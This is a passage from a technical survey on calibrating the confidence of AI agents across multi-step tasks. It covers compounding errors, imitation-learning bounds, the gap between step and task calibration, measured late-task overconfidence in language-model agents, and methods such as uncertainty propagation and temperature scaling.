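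|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.950 | 0.988 | 0.038 |
| 20 | 0.818 | 0.358 | 0.772 | 0.413 |
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.077 | 0.469 | 0.392 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.006 | 0.048 | 0.042 |

The loss peaks at about 0.45 for tasks of around 31 steps. For a single decision, Hu and Wu's bound limits the loss to twice the ECE, or 0.08 here. The bound doesn't apply to the payoff of a whole task, where the same error at each step can cause a loss more than five times that limit.

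In very long tasks, the loss from overconfidence shrinks again, but only because even an agent with calibrated confidence rarely succeeds. Overconfidence still does harm if the agent can choose whether to start. Suppose starting a 100-step task deducts 0.1 from the agent's reward. The agent with calibrated confidence expects a reward of 0.048 before the deduction, so it declines. The overconfident agent expects 0.366, so it starts, and on average it ends up 0.094 worse off than if it had declined.

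Underconfidence is harmful too. If the classifier reports 97% on easy inputs instead of 99%, an agent with 20 steps to complete calculates that it should ask about everything. It then gets 0.60 and loses the whole 0.172 that confidence could have added. On a single input, the same mistake loses 0.008.

### Errors that agents can undo

The formula p^T, for T independent steps that each succeed with probability p, appears in much of the literature on language-model agents. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses it to work out how long a task can be before the success rate falls to a chosen level s. Solving p^H = s gives

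H = ln s / ln p.

In the worked example, an agent that never asks has an even chance of completing a task of about 13 steps. Asking on hard inputs raises its success rate per step from 95% to 99.2%, which gives it the same chance of completing a task of about 86 steps. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers the equivalent idea that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute the task would take a human, so their chance of success halves with each fixed increase in task length. The paper describes its evidence as only suggestive, and the agents it studied are now old. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey from August 2026, concludes that independent errors are a useful null model but not a confirmed law.

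Errors at different steps are often related, and agents sometimes notice a mistake and fix it. *When to Intervene?* (2026) counted 1,202 errors by agents operating a desktop computer, and the agents recovered from 54.8% of them without help. On web tasks, they recovered from 32.8% of 201 errors. Recovery typically took two steps. Smaller models seem to do worse. *ReflectPO* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on tasks that require a series of tool calls. The model recovered from 18.7% of its erroneous steps and corrected every error in 14.2% of the trajectories that contained any.

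Recovery from errors can raise or lower the value of confidence, depending on how many errors the agent undoes. Suppose the agent in the 20-step example undoes 54.8% of its errors without penalty, whichever kind of input they occur on. Never asking then yields 0.633 instead of 0.358, and asking on hard inputs yields 0.850 instead of 0.772. The gain from confidence rises from 0.172 to 0.217 because recovery removes some of the errors on easy inputs, where asking isn't worthwhile. But if the agent undoes 90% of its errors, never asking yields 0.905 and asking on hard inputs yields 0.904, so confidence is worth practically nothing.

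An agent has to detect an error before it can undo it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models a run with three states: clean, contaminated by an error, and irreversibly failed. In this model, long-run survival depends mainly on how quickly the agent detects errors and returns to the clean state. The paper also cites an analysis of 2,518 trajectories in which agents rarely caught their own errors. Confidence that drops after a mistake could help an agent detect it, even if that confidence was too high when the agent made the mistake.

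For recoverable errors, the step rule changes slightly. The agent should ask when (1 − p)D > c, where D is the agent's expected payoff after a right answer minus its expected payoff after a wrong one. If no mistake can be fixed, D is S. If every mistake can be fixed later for 0.05, D is 0.05 and the agent never asks, as with the unconnected decisions.

### Why errors can grow with the square of the horizon

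The classic theory of accumulating errors comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert. The simplest method, behavior cloning, trains a classifier to predict the expert's action in each situation in the demonstrations. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that small prediction errors can add up, making the system perform worse than the expert by an amount that grows with the square of the horizon, the number of steps in the task.

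Let J(π) be the learner's expected total cost over T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1, and let J(π*) be the expert's. Let ε be the learner's average error rate in the situations the expert visits. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

Until its first mistake, the learner does exactly what the expert would do, so it meets the same situations. Over T steps in those situations, the chance of any mistake is at most Tε. After a mistake, the learner may be somewhere the expert never went. Its training provides no guarantee there, so it may incur the maximum loss at every remaining step, for a total of at most T. The expected extra loss is therefore at most Tε times T, or T²ε. With an error rate of 0.1%, this bound is 0.4 for a 20-step task and 10 for a 100-step task. If the predictions were unconnected and each mistake added a loss of 1, the figures would be 0.02 and 0.1.

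Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems do show this quadratic growth. They cite a result by Kääriäinen about sequences in which each prediction depends on the one before. For example, suppose a learner has to continue the string 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on by flipping its own last output, and fails to flip 1% of the time. After one failure, every output is wrong until another failure puts it back in step. Over 100 steps, it gets about 29 outputs wrong on average. If it saw the correct previous symbol each time, it would average only one mistake.

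Calibration has the same weakness, because a learner that has made one mistake may, like the delivery robot after its swerve, be in situations where nobody has checked its confidence.

Learning to recover makes the growth linear in many tasks. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell let u be the largest extra cost of one wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. They also measure ε in the situations that the learner itself gets into. Now imagine replacing the expert by the learner one step at a time. Each replacement adds at most u times the chance that the two disagree at that step, and adding up all T steps gives

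J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

If the expert can recover from a wrong action within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is, and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If a wrong action is unrecoverable, u can be as large as T, and the extra cost can again grow with the square of T. u is the worst case of D in the step rule, expressed as a cost. The difficulty of recovering from an error therefore determines both how fast errors accumulate and how much cost the agent should accept to avoid one.

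Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm, DAgger, to get a low error rate in the learner's own situations. The learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of the resulting policies does nearly as well in its own situations as the best single policy could do across all the situations collected. In their 2010 experiments, DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros.

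### When the square is avoidable

A decade later, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) showed that the quadratic growth affects every method in the worst case, not just behavior cloning. This holds even when the learner can ask the expert questions during training. The proof constructs tasks in which a learner can't recover once it reaches an unfamiliar situation.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that the square is often avoidable without such questions. The older argument fixes an error rate per step and multiplies twice by T. They instead bound the chance that the learner and the expert disagree anywhere on a trajectory. If all rewards on a trajectory add up to at most R, the learner's shortfall is at most R times this chance. They assume that the expert is deterministic and belongs to the set Π of policies the learner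 can represent. If the learner trains with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes it for giving the expert's actions low probability, then with n demonstrations and probability at least 1 − δ the shortfall is at most

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

The horizon doesn't appear in this formula. If each step can earn up to 1, R equals T and the growth is linear, so a task twice as long needs about twice as many demonstrations instead of four times as many. This is consistent with the 2010 theorem, which takes ε as given. Foster and colleagues show that ε can get smaller when longer demonstrations contain more information. They tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the learner's shortfall relative to the total reward did not grow with the horizon.

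This result requires the learner to use the same parameters at every step, as most neural networks do. If it learns a separate rule for each step, log |Π| grows with the horizon T, and the dependence on T² returns. If the expert acts randomly, the number of demonstrations needed can also grow with T², even with shared parameters.

The most questionable condition is that the learner can represent the expert's behavior exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when it can't. The paper compares the learner's error with that of the best policy it could represent, measuring error as a statistical distance between distributions over whole trajectories. Any method that minimizes a sum of per-step losses, including standard next-token training of language models, can end up with an error larger than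 the best possible one by a factor proportional to T. A constant factor is possible in principle, but the known method for achieving it takes an impractical amount of computation.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with a one-parameter model in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*. In common contexts, the tokens should be fair coin tosses, which requires the parameter to be zero. In a rare context, which occurs once in T sequences, all T tokens are 1s. That context contributes little to the distance between the whole distributions, but each of its tokens adds to the training loss. Together they push the parameter to its maximum, which makes the model's predictions wrong in the common contexts. For a simple class of models with two possible tokens, Jiang and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that reduces the amplification factor from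 order T to order √T. For sequences of 10,000 tokens, the factor is then on the order of 100 instead of 10,000. They also prove that, under a standard assumption about computational complexity, no efficient algorithm that returns a model from this class does better in general.

The problem is harder for robots because their actions are continuous. A robot arm never repeats the expert's movement exactly, so the chance of an exact match is not very informative. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the horizon even in stable systems, where the effect of a small push dies away. This can happen because the demonstrations may fit two systems equally well, and a correction that steadies one destabilizes the other. In the paper's simulation of such a case, random commands caused larger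 errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy, because the errors from random commands didn't accumulate.

The exponential growth applies to imitators whose actions vary smoothly with the situation and contain no randomness, or only noise that is the same in every situation. Robots can avoid it by committing to several actions at a time ("action chunking"), by using a more flexible kind of randomness, or by learning from demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations. In practice these remedies may not be enough. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) examined how errors spread in imitation policies that use chunks. It found that clearly stable states were uncommon and that errors often grew where their rate of spread could be determined. The paper recommends explicitly training policies to recover from errors instead of expecting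 them to pick this up through imitation.

None of these learners can decline to act. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies a learner that can stop partway, for example when a car trained on dry roads meets a blizzard. The learner has labeled demonstrations from the old environment, but only records of the situations an expert went through in the new one, without the expert's actions. It follows one policy that fits the demonstrations, compares it at each step with a small set of others that fit them equally well, and stops as soon as any of them would act differently.

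The straightforward approach of testing each step separately needs an amount of data that grows with the square of the horizon. Judging the trajectory as a whole removes this dependence if the total cost of a trajectory is bounded. The learner then rarely stops in the old environment, and in the new one it does almost as well as the expert until it stops. However, this measure doesn't penalize stopping, so the guarantee covers avoiding harm but doesn't ensure that the learner finishes the task.

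### When only the best estimate matters

In linear-quadratic control, a well-known class of sequential problems, the best action doesn't depend on the agent's confidence. The next state in these problems is a linear function of the current state and the action, plus random noise, and the penalty grows with the square of the distance from a target. The agent should act as if its best estimate of the state were exactly right, a property called certainty equivalence.

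A robot that tries to follow a straight line illustrates why. Let x be its distance from the line and u the distance it steers sideways, so that its next position is x + u plus noise with variance w. Steering costs ru². The future cost of being at position x is kx² plus a constant, where k is a positive number that depends on the steps remaining. The robot doesn't know x exactly, but its estimate has mean m and variance v. Its expected cost is

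ru² + k[(m + u)² + v + w].

The variance v adds the same amount to the cost for every u, so the best action, u = −km/(r + k), depends only on m. With k = r = 1, a robot that believes it is 2 meters left of the line should steer 1 meter right, whether its estimate is accurate to a few centimeters or to a meter. This also holds over many steps. The robot knows how far it steered and can account for that, so its actions don't affect how uncertain it will be later.

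Confidence still matters because overconfidence in a sensor can shift the mean estimate and lead to the wrong action. Suppose the robot's earlier estimate puts it 2 meters to the left of the line, a new sensor reading puts it on the line, and both have a variance of 1. The best combined estimate gives them equal weight and puts the robot 1 meter to the left, so it steers half a meter. If the sensor wrongly reports a variance of 0.25, the robot gives the reading a weight of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 80%. The combined estimate is then only 0.4 meters to the left, so the robot steers 0.2 meters.

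Certainty equivalence depends on how errors are penalized and on the robot being unable to get better information through its actions. Suppose a staircase begins 1 meter to the right of where the robot expects to end up. If the robot's position has a standard deviation of 10 centimeters, it is practically certain not to fall. If the standard deviation is 1 meter, it has a 16% chance of ending up over the edge. The linear-quadratic rule gives the same move in both cases, because a penalty based on squared distance from the line can't represent an unrecoverable fall.

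## Why confidence in each step does not give confidence in the whole task

An agent deciding whether to hand over its task needs task confidence, but often it has only step confidence, its reported probability of getting a single step right. Multiplying the step confidences was correct in the worked example (0.95²⁰ = 0.358 over 20 steps) because the steps were independent. An agent's steps usually aren't independent, because each one builds on those before it, so the product can be wrong even if every step confidence is perfectly calibrated.

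### Step calibration and task calibration

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* defines calibration separately for steps and for tasks. Let Yₜ be 1 if step t achieves its own local goal and 0 if it doesn't, and let cₜ be the agent's confidence in that step. The agent's step confidence is calibrated if

Pr(Yₜ = 1 | cₜ = p) = p, for every p.

Now let Y be 1 if the whole task succeeds, and let bₜ be the task confidence that the agent reports at step t. Each such report is a checkpoint. Task confidence is calibrated if

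Pr(Y = 1 | bₜ = r) = r, for every r and at every step t separately.

At step t, this probability covers only the trajectories that last that long.

Task confidence can be calibrated over all steps combined but wrong at each step taken separately. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and, before every step, reports 60% confidence that the whole task will succeed. Fifty tasks end after one step, and all of them succeed. The other 50 take a second step, and 20 of them succeed. Of the agent's 150 reports, 90 belong to tasks that succeeded, so 60% is exactly right overall. But the success rate is 70% for tasks at the first step and only 40% for tasks that reach the second. A supervisor who trusts the report at the second step will leave the agent alone too often.

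### Two parcels and a coin

Suppose a robot has to deliver parcels to two neighbors, and the task succeeds only if both are at home. Each neighbor is at home on half of all days. The robot tries both doors every day and reports 50% confidence in each delivery. Both reports are calibrated, and their product is 25%.

If both neighbors are at home when a fair coin lands heads and both are out when it lands tails, the true chance of success is 1/2. If one is at home only on heads and the other only on tails, the chance is 0. The robot's confidence in each step is the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only these confidences can be right in both.

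For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the missing information is the correlation ρ between their outcomes:

Pr(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

For the parcels this is 1/4 + ρ/4, which gives 1/2 when ρ is 1 and 0 when ρ is −1.

Correlation between step failures adds little error to the estimate when a task is short and its steps are reliable. If two steps each succeed 95% of the time, multiplying their success rates gives 0.9025, and the true chance that both succeed must be between 0.90 and 0.95. With 20 such steps, multiplying gives 0.358, but the true chance can be anything from 0, if every task fails at exactly one step, to 0.95, if all 20 steps fail on the same tasks.

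### Which probabilities multiply

The chance R that all T steps succeed always equals a product of conditional success rates:

R = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T,

where qₖ is the chance that step k succeeds if all earlier steps have succeeded. For neighbors who are always at home together, this gives 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. For neighbors who are never at home together, it gives 1/2 × 0 = 0.

These conditional rates are hard to estimate for late steps, because only trajectories without an earlier error count towards them. If an agent makes independent errors on 5% of its steps, about 377 of 1,000 trajectories reach step 20 without an error, and about six reach step 100.

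Now let pₖ be the overall success rate of step k, whatever happened before. To see how far the product of these rates can be from R, replace each qₖ by pₖ, one at a time. All the other factors are between 0 and 1, so a replacement changes the product by at most |qₖ − pₖ|. Since q₁ and p₁ are the same, this gives the paper's bound:

|R − p₁p₂…p_T| ≤ |q₂ − p₂| + |q₃ − p₃| + … + |q_T − p_T|.

The size of each gap depends on ρₖ, the correlation between success at step k and success at all the steps before it. Let Rₖ₋₁ be the chance that the first k − 1 steps all succeed. Then

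qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ · √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) · √((1 − Rₖ₋₁)/Rₖ₋₁).

This follows because qₖ − pₖ is the covariance of the two events divided by Rₖ₋₁, and the covariance is their correlation times the product of their standard deviations.

The last factor grows as an error-free record becomes rarer. With success rates of about 90%, it is 0.33 at step 2 and 2.5 at step 20, so a correlation of 0.1 produces a gap of 0.01 at step 2 and 0.076 at step 20. The bound adds up all these gaps, so it soon stops being useful. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, but over 20 steps at these rates, the bound exceeds 1 once the correlations reach about 0.13.

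An early mistake tends to cause later ones, which makes ρₖ positive. The product of the steps' success rates is then lower than the chance that every step succeeds, so correlated errors can't by themselves explain why a product of confidences is too high. Overconfidence at each step can explain it. If an agent reports 98% confidence on steps that succeed 95% of the time, the product of its confidences over 20 independent steps is 0.668, but the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.358.

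Multiplying step confidences can sometimes give the right confidence for the whole task when each one reflects the task's difficulty. Suppose an agent does 20-step tasks, half of them easy, with a 99% success rate per step, and half hard, with 91%. Errors are independent within each kind of task. If the agent reports the average of 95% at every step, the product is 0.358, but 48% of its tasks succeed. The product is too low because the average ignores difficulty, which is the only source of correlation between errors at different steps. If the agent instead reports 99% on easy tasks and 91% on hard ones, the products are 0.818 and 0.152, which match the success rates for each kind of task.

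### Agents that retry

Multiplying step success rates, even conditional ones, gives the chance of completing the task only if a single failed step makes the whole task fail. Agents that repeat a failed search or revise a plan can still succeed after a failed step. The 20-step agent that undoes 54.8% of its errors succeeds 63% of the time, although the product of its step success rates is 36%.

A different definition of a successful step avoids this problem. Let Yₜ be 1 if the task can still succeed after step t, and 0 otherwise. A failed search that the agent can repeat then counts as a success, while an email to the wrong person may count as a failure. Once Yₜ becomes 0 it stays 0, so the task succeeds exactly when Yₜ is 1 at every step, even if the agent retries.

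The new label also changes the parcel example when the neighbors are never at home together. The task is then impossible from the start, so the first label is always 0 and a report of 50% is no longer calibrated. But overall success rates still don't multiply. When the neighbors are always at home together, each label is 1 on half of all days, and 1/2 × 1/2 is still the wrong answer. The new label does make the link between steps and task exact, so the product of conditional rates applies to agents that retry.

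However, the agent can't observe this label while it works. To know whether the task can still succeed, it would have to solve much of the problem that task confidence was meant to address. The agent can more easily check whether a step achieved its local goal, but this doesn't determine whether the task will succeed.

Another way to allow for retries is to model how the agent moves between states, a method that *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* attributes to Tran-Truong and Le. Suppose an agent that is on track has a 10% chance of finishing successfully at each step and a 5% chance of making an error. After an error, each step has a 30% chance of getting it back on track and a 10% chance of ruining the task. Otherwise it stays where it is. If a and e are the chances of eventual success from the two states, then

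a = 0.10 + 0.85a + 0.05e and e = 0.30a + 0.60e.

The solution is a = 0.89 and e = 0.67, so an error lowers the chance of success by 22 percentage points. Under the product rule, the chance of success after an error would be zero. The agent can use these numbers only if it knows whether it has made an error.

### How strongly steps depend on one another

The same paper measures both overconfidence and correlation. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, answered chains of four unrelated questions, and a chain succeeded only if all four answers were right. When the questions were grade-school math problems in a single conversation, 42% of chains succeeded. The product of the actual success rates was 37.2%, while the product of the model's stated confidences averaged 84.0%. Overconfidence therefore raised the estimate by 46.8 percentage points, while dependence between steps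 accounted for a difference of only 4.8 points.

There is little reason to expect errors on unrelated questions to be correlated. The correlation was 0.089 in this condition and close to zero in the other three, which used separate conversations or trivia questions. The researchers also fitted a simple model to summaries of each chain's confidences, such as their mean and minimum. This reduced the ECE for whole chains from 0.42 to 0.145, even though the model did not account for any dependence between steps. The main problem for these chains was the step confidences themselves.

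Correlation mattered more in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents do chores such as finding and moving objects. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, played 512 episodes of up to 50 steps. A step counted as right if it didn't increase the number of actions still needed to finish the task, as calculated by the benchmark's planner. Multiplying step success rates gave a 49.0% chance of getting through 20 steps without a wrong one, but the actual figure was 62.2%. For 50 steps, the product was 13.9% and the actual figure 27.4%. The difference barely grew in percentage points, but the product fell from about four fifths of the actual figure to half of it. Both errors were within the bound, which was 0.233 for 20 steps and 0.757 for 50.

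The size of the correlation depends heavily on what counts as a right step. The researchers compared repeated attempts at the same game, so that differences in difficulty between games wouldn't create a correlation. For Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation was 0.035 under the lenient definition above and 0.395 under a strict one based on progress toward the goal. For Llama-3.1-8B, an older open model, it was 0.021 under the lenient definition, with an interval that includes zero, and 0.265 under the strict one. The lenient definition counts nearly every step as right, which leaves few errors to compare.

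### Overconfidence late in a task

The researchers also asked agents for task confidence at every step and scored it with the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). This is ordinary ECE, treating every checkpoint as a separate case and the task's final outcome as its result. It needs no labels for individual steps and works for agents that retry. But it is weaker than task calibration because it pools all checkpoints. The agent in the earlier example that always reports 60% has a TC-ECE of zero.

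Pooling hid a large error when Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one article. The model could search up to five times before its final answer. Its TC-ECE was 0.125, but its reported confidence was too low at the start and far too high at the end.

| Step | Trajectories that reached it | Average task confidence | Success rate | Gap | Gap after recalibration |
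|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.49 | 0.66 | −0.17 | −0.07 |
| 2 | 299 | 0.63 | 0.66 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 256 | 0.84 | 0.68 | +0.16 | +0.01 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.62 | 0.35 | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| 5 | 29 | 0.56 | 0.28 | +0.28 | +0.32 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.45 | 0.13 | +0.32 | +0.41 |

For the last column, the researchers fitted one correction to the reports from all steps. This cut the TC-ECE to a low 0.028 but left the reports at steps 4 to 6 about as overconfident as before. Most checkpoints come from the first three steps, so those steps largely determine both the correction and the score.

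Finding the step with the worst ECE doesn't reliably expose the problem either, because small groups have a high ECE by chance. The worst step's ECE was 2.3 times the pooled ECE for the real agent, and typically 2.2 times in simulations of a perfectly calibrated agent with the same numbers of checkpoints. The signed gap in the table (average confidence minus success rate) shows the pattern and needs less data.

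All four models were overconfident in late steps. For ALFWorld, "early" and "late" in the next table mean the first and last ten of the 50 possible steps.

| Model and task | Success rate | TC-ECE | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.657 | 0.125 | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 0.717 | 0.248 | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.514 | 0.209 | −0.117 | +0.420 |
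| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.317 | 0.650 | +0.301 | +0.832 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable of the four, answered the questions better than Qwen2.5-32B but was worse calibrated. Its late gap comes from only 13 checkpoints, so the exact size is uncertain. The researchers tested only small models, not Gemini, on the long household tasks.

On ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence in individual steps was too low at all 50 steps, and more so toward the end, when its confidence in the whole task was much too high. Checking one kind of confidence therefore doesn't show whether the other is calibrated.

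To test whether the reports contained useful information, the researchers compared them with a forecast based only on the step number. On ALFWorld, this forecast separated successes from failures far better than Qwen3.5-9B's own reports did, with an AUROC of 0.755 compared with 0.533. Unsuccessful episodes tend to run until the step limit, so a high step number predicts failure. Llama-3.1-8B's reports had an AUROC of 0.293, worse than chance. This may partly be another effect of late overconfidence, because the figure pools all steps, confidence rose over time, and most late checkpoints came from failed episodes.

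Correcting Llama-3.1-8B's confidence reports brought their calibration error (TC-ECE) below 0.001, but it also turned them into a constant forecast, with an AUROC of 0.498 (chance is 0.5). On HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro's reports ranked outcomes better than the step number did, but the results for Qwen2.5-32B were too uncertain to show whether its reports did too.

A fair comparison can use only the number of steps taken so far, because the final length of a trajectory is unknown while the agent is still working. Final length is also strongly related to the outcome. On HotpotQA, 77% of Qwen2.5-32B's three-step trajectories succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the six-step limit.

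In ALFWorld episodes with an error, Qwen3.5-9B made its first one about a third of the way through, and its average confidence in that action was 86%. In 60% of these episodes, it later reached a point where it needed no more actions to finish than before the error. Yet only 10% of them ended in success. The researchers attribute this to the steps agents spend undoing the damage. Harder games probably also produce more errors, so the figures don't show how many episodes failed because of a single error.

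### Passing uncertainty from step to step

Several methods try to carry uncertainty forward instead of multiplying confidences. An early one comes from Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, which combines the uncertainty Uᵢ of each of N steps into a score for the whole trajectory:

U = √((1/N) Σᵢ (WᵢUᵢ)²).

Uᵢ comes from the probabilities the language model gave to the words it wrote at step i. The weight Wᵢ is larger when the agent seems to be off track. To set Wᵢ, the method measures how far the agent's work has moved from the original question and how poorly the latest search result fits the action that produced it. A statistical model trained on hand-labeled steps then classifies the agent as on track, somewhat off track or far off track.

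The tests used models that are now old. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, Llama 3 70B's uncertainty scores had an AUROC of 0.629 with equal weights and 0.783 with the learned ones. Weights taken directly from the two distances reached 0.809, so the improvement seems to come from checking whether the agent is still working on the question. With GPT-4o on HotpotQA, the learned weights did not improve on equal weights (0.778 versus 0.782).

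Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, split the uncertainty about each decision into two parts. If x is the task and yₜ the decision at step t, then

H(yₜ | x) = H(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x) + I(yₜ; y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ | x).

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the possible decisions are. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains once the earlier decisions are fixed. The second, called mutual information, is the uncertainty that comes from those earlier decisions. Suppose an agent picks one of two databases at random and then always opens the main table of the one it picked. Someone who looks only at the second step sees no uncertainty, even though the agent was equally likely to open either table.

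Calculating exactly how much uncertainty a step inherits from earlier steps would require exploring every path the agent might have taken. UProp instead samples ten trajectories, with ten possible decisions at each step. The more the alternatives at an earlier step differ from the decision the agent took, the more uncertainty that step passes on.

In tests with five language models on tasks in a Linux system, UProp had an average AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.748 for the best simpler method, which averaged the uncertainty of the steps. On StrategyQA, UProp had 0.628 and the simpler method 0.593. Leaving out the uncertainty inherited from earlier steps lowered the AUROC on the Linux tasks by between 0.044 and 0.067, so it did add information. Duan and colleagues also found that inherited uncertainty dominates after the first few steps. This is partly because the calculation adds a term for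 every earlier step, though the final score corrects for length.

Sampling a single step's decision a hundred times takes a lot of compute, and an agent that sends messages or deletes files can't safely run its task ten times to see what happens. Entropy can also be high because the agent is choosing among several actions that would all work, so high entropy doesn't always mean danger.

The tests of both methods measured only how well their scores rank outcomes. A supervisor can use such scores to see which of two trajectories looks riskier, but the handover rule requires a probability. Estimating that probability requires a record of past outcomes, which *Agentic Confidence Calibration* uses directly to train its estimates.

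A proposal by Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, would update a confidence figure as the agent works:

cₜ = δ · rₜ + (1 − δ) · cₜ₋₁ · γₜ₋₁.

Here rₜ is the raw confidence in the current step, δ is its weight, and γₜ₋₁ is the probability the agent had given to the kind of tool reply it then received. With δ = 0.4 and both confidences at 90%, the combined confidence stays at 90% if the agent was certain it would get that kind of reply, but falls to 41% if it had given it a 10% chance.

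The formula adjusts sensibly to surprises but does not ensure calibration. If the agent assigns a 70% chance to every reply it gets, and its raw confidence stays at 90%, the formula's output settles at 62% regardless of how often its tasks succeed. Mao has preliminary results for reasoning problems and plans to test the method on agents that use tools.

### When the next step gets only text

In many systems, one component passes its result to another as plain text. A planner might send a search query to a component that runs the search and writes an answer. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this handoff often loses the uncertainty behind the result. In the paper's example, a model choosing among three queries sends the same one whether it gives them probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2% or 36%, 34% and 30%.

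Suppose the three queries correspond to three readings of a user's request, only the correct reading leads to success, and the probabilities are calibrated. Suppose also that the next component succeeds 95% of the time when it gets the correct query. The task then succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 in the first case and 0.36 × 0.95 = 0.34 in the second. The next component can't distinguish the two cases. If they are equally common, it can be calibrated by always reporting 62%, but that figure doesn't help anyone decide when to ask the user what they meant.

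Sending the probability along with the query would solve this example, because the chain rule needs that number. Shi and colleagues report that, for every model they tested, downstream components were less overconfident when they received an uncertainty signal. They still consider a single number insufficient, because it doesn't show why the sender was unsure. The agent should ask the user about an ambiguous request, but search again if the search results are thin. The next component can check whether the results look thin, but it can't recover the other readings of the request that the planner considered.

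They suggest passing on part of the model's internal state as well. In a small experiment, they sampled 20 answers to each HotpotQA question from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and labeled a question as uncertain if its answers differed in meaning. The model's internal state predicted this label better than the answer alone, the answer with a score, or the answer with a verbal description of the uncertainty, so it contains information about how much the model's answers vary. The experiment didn't test whether a second component would use that information to complete more tasks. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which companies that sell models over the internet usually don't provide.

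## How systems estimate their own confidence

The step rule and the handover rule both need a probability as input. In order of increasing computation, the methods for estimating it range from rescaling scores that a network already computes to retraining the agent on the outcomes of thousands of its own attempts.

### Rescaling a classifier's scores

A classifier computes a raw score zₖ for each label k. It converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Temperature scaling first divides every score by a constant T, the temperature:

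pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Suppose the delivery robot's classifier scores a picture 4 for "clear", 1 for "blocked" and 0 for "stairs". Its confidence in "clear" is 94% at a temperature of 1 and 74% at a temperature of 2. The highest score stays the highest at any temperature, so the label doesn't change.

Platt scaling, an older method for yes-or-no predictions, fits two constants instead of one. If z is the raw score for "yes", the rescaled probability is

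p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b))).

The constant b matters if a system is usually wrong, because a temperature can lower a yes-or-no probability of 90% towards 50% but never below it, while b can lower it to 10%.

Engineers choose these constants by minimizing the log loss on labeled examples that the network hasn't trained on. The log loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the right label. In 2017, Guo and colleagues used this method to cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 0.165 to 0.013 on CIFAR-100. A more flexible version, which fits a matrix of constants, raised the ECE to 0.255. It had to fit about 10,000 constants using only 5,000 pictures.

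Even a single constant can be fitted badly if the labeled set is small. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that a single best temperature exists if the classifier makes at least one mistake on the set. If it makes none, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the rescaled confidence approaches 100% on every input. A classifier that is right 99% of the time has a 61% chance of making no mistakes on 50 examples. A simple precaution is to forbid temperatures below 1, so rescaling can never increase confidence.

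A temperature that suits ordinary pictures may also be wrong for unusual ones, as it was for one of Hekler and colleagues' networks on corrupted images. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) had already found, in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, that the ECE after temperature scaling rises significantly as pictures become more distorted. Temperature scaling applies the same correction to every picture, even those unlike the training data.

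### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process makes uncertainty depend directly on distance from the training data. It treats the function to be learned as random and assumes that its values at two inputs are more strongly correlated the closer the inputs are. A common choice for the correlation at distance d is

k(d) = exp(−d²/2ℓ²),

where the length ℓ sets how quickly the correlation fades. Suppose the function has a variance of 1 before there are any data, and the model then gets one measurement with noise variance s². At distance d from that measurement, the remaining variance is

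v(d) = 1 − k(d)² / (1 + s²).

If s² is 0.1, the variance is 0.09 at the measured point, 0.67 at distance ℓ and practically 1 at distance 3ℓ, so far from the data the model is as uncertain as it was at the start. A Gaussian-process classifier converts the function's value into a probability and averages that probability over the remaining uncertainty in the value. With the usual starting assumptions, its confidence in a yes-or-no answer returns to 50% far from the training data. If a picture of a hedge at an odd angle is far from every training picture, the robot's confidence that the path is clear would be near 50% instead of 97%.

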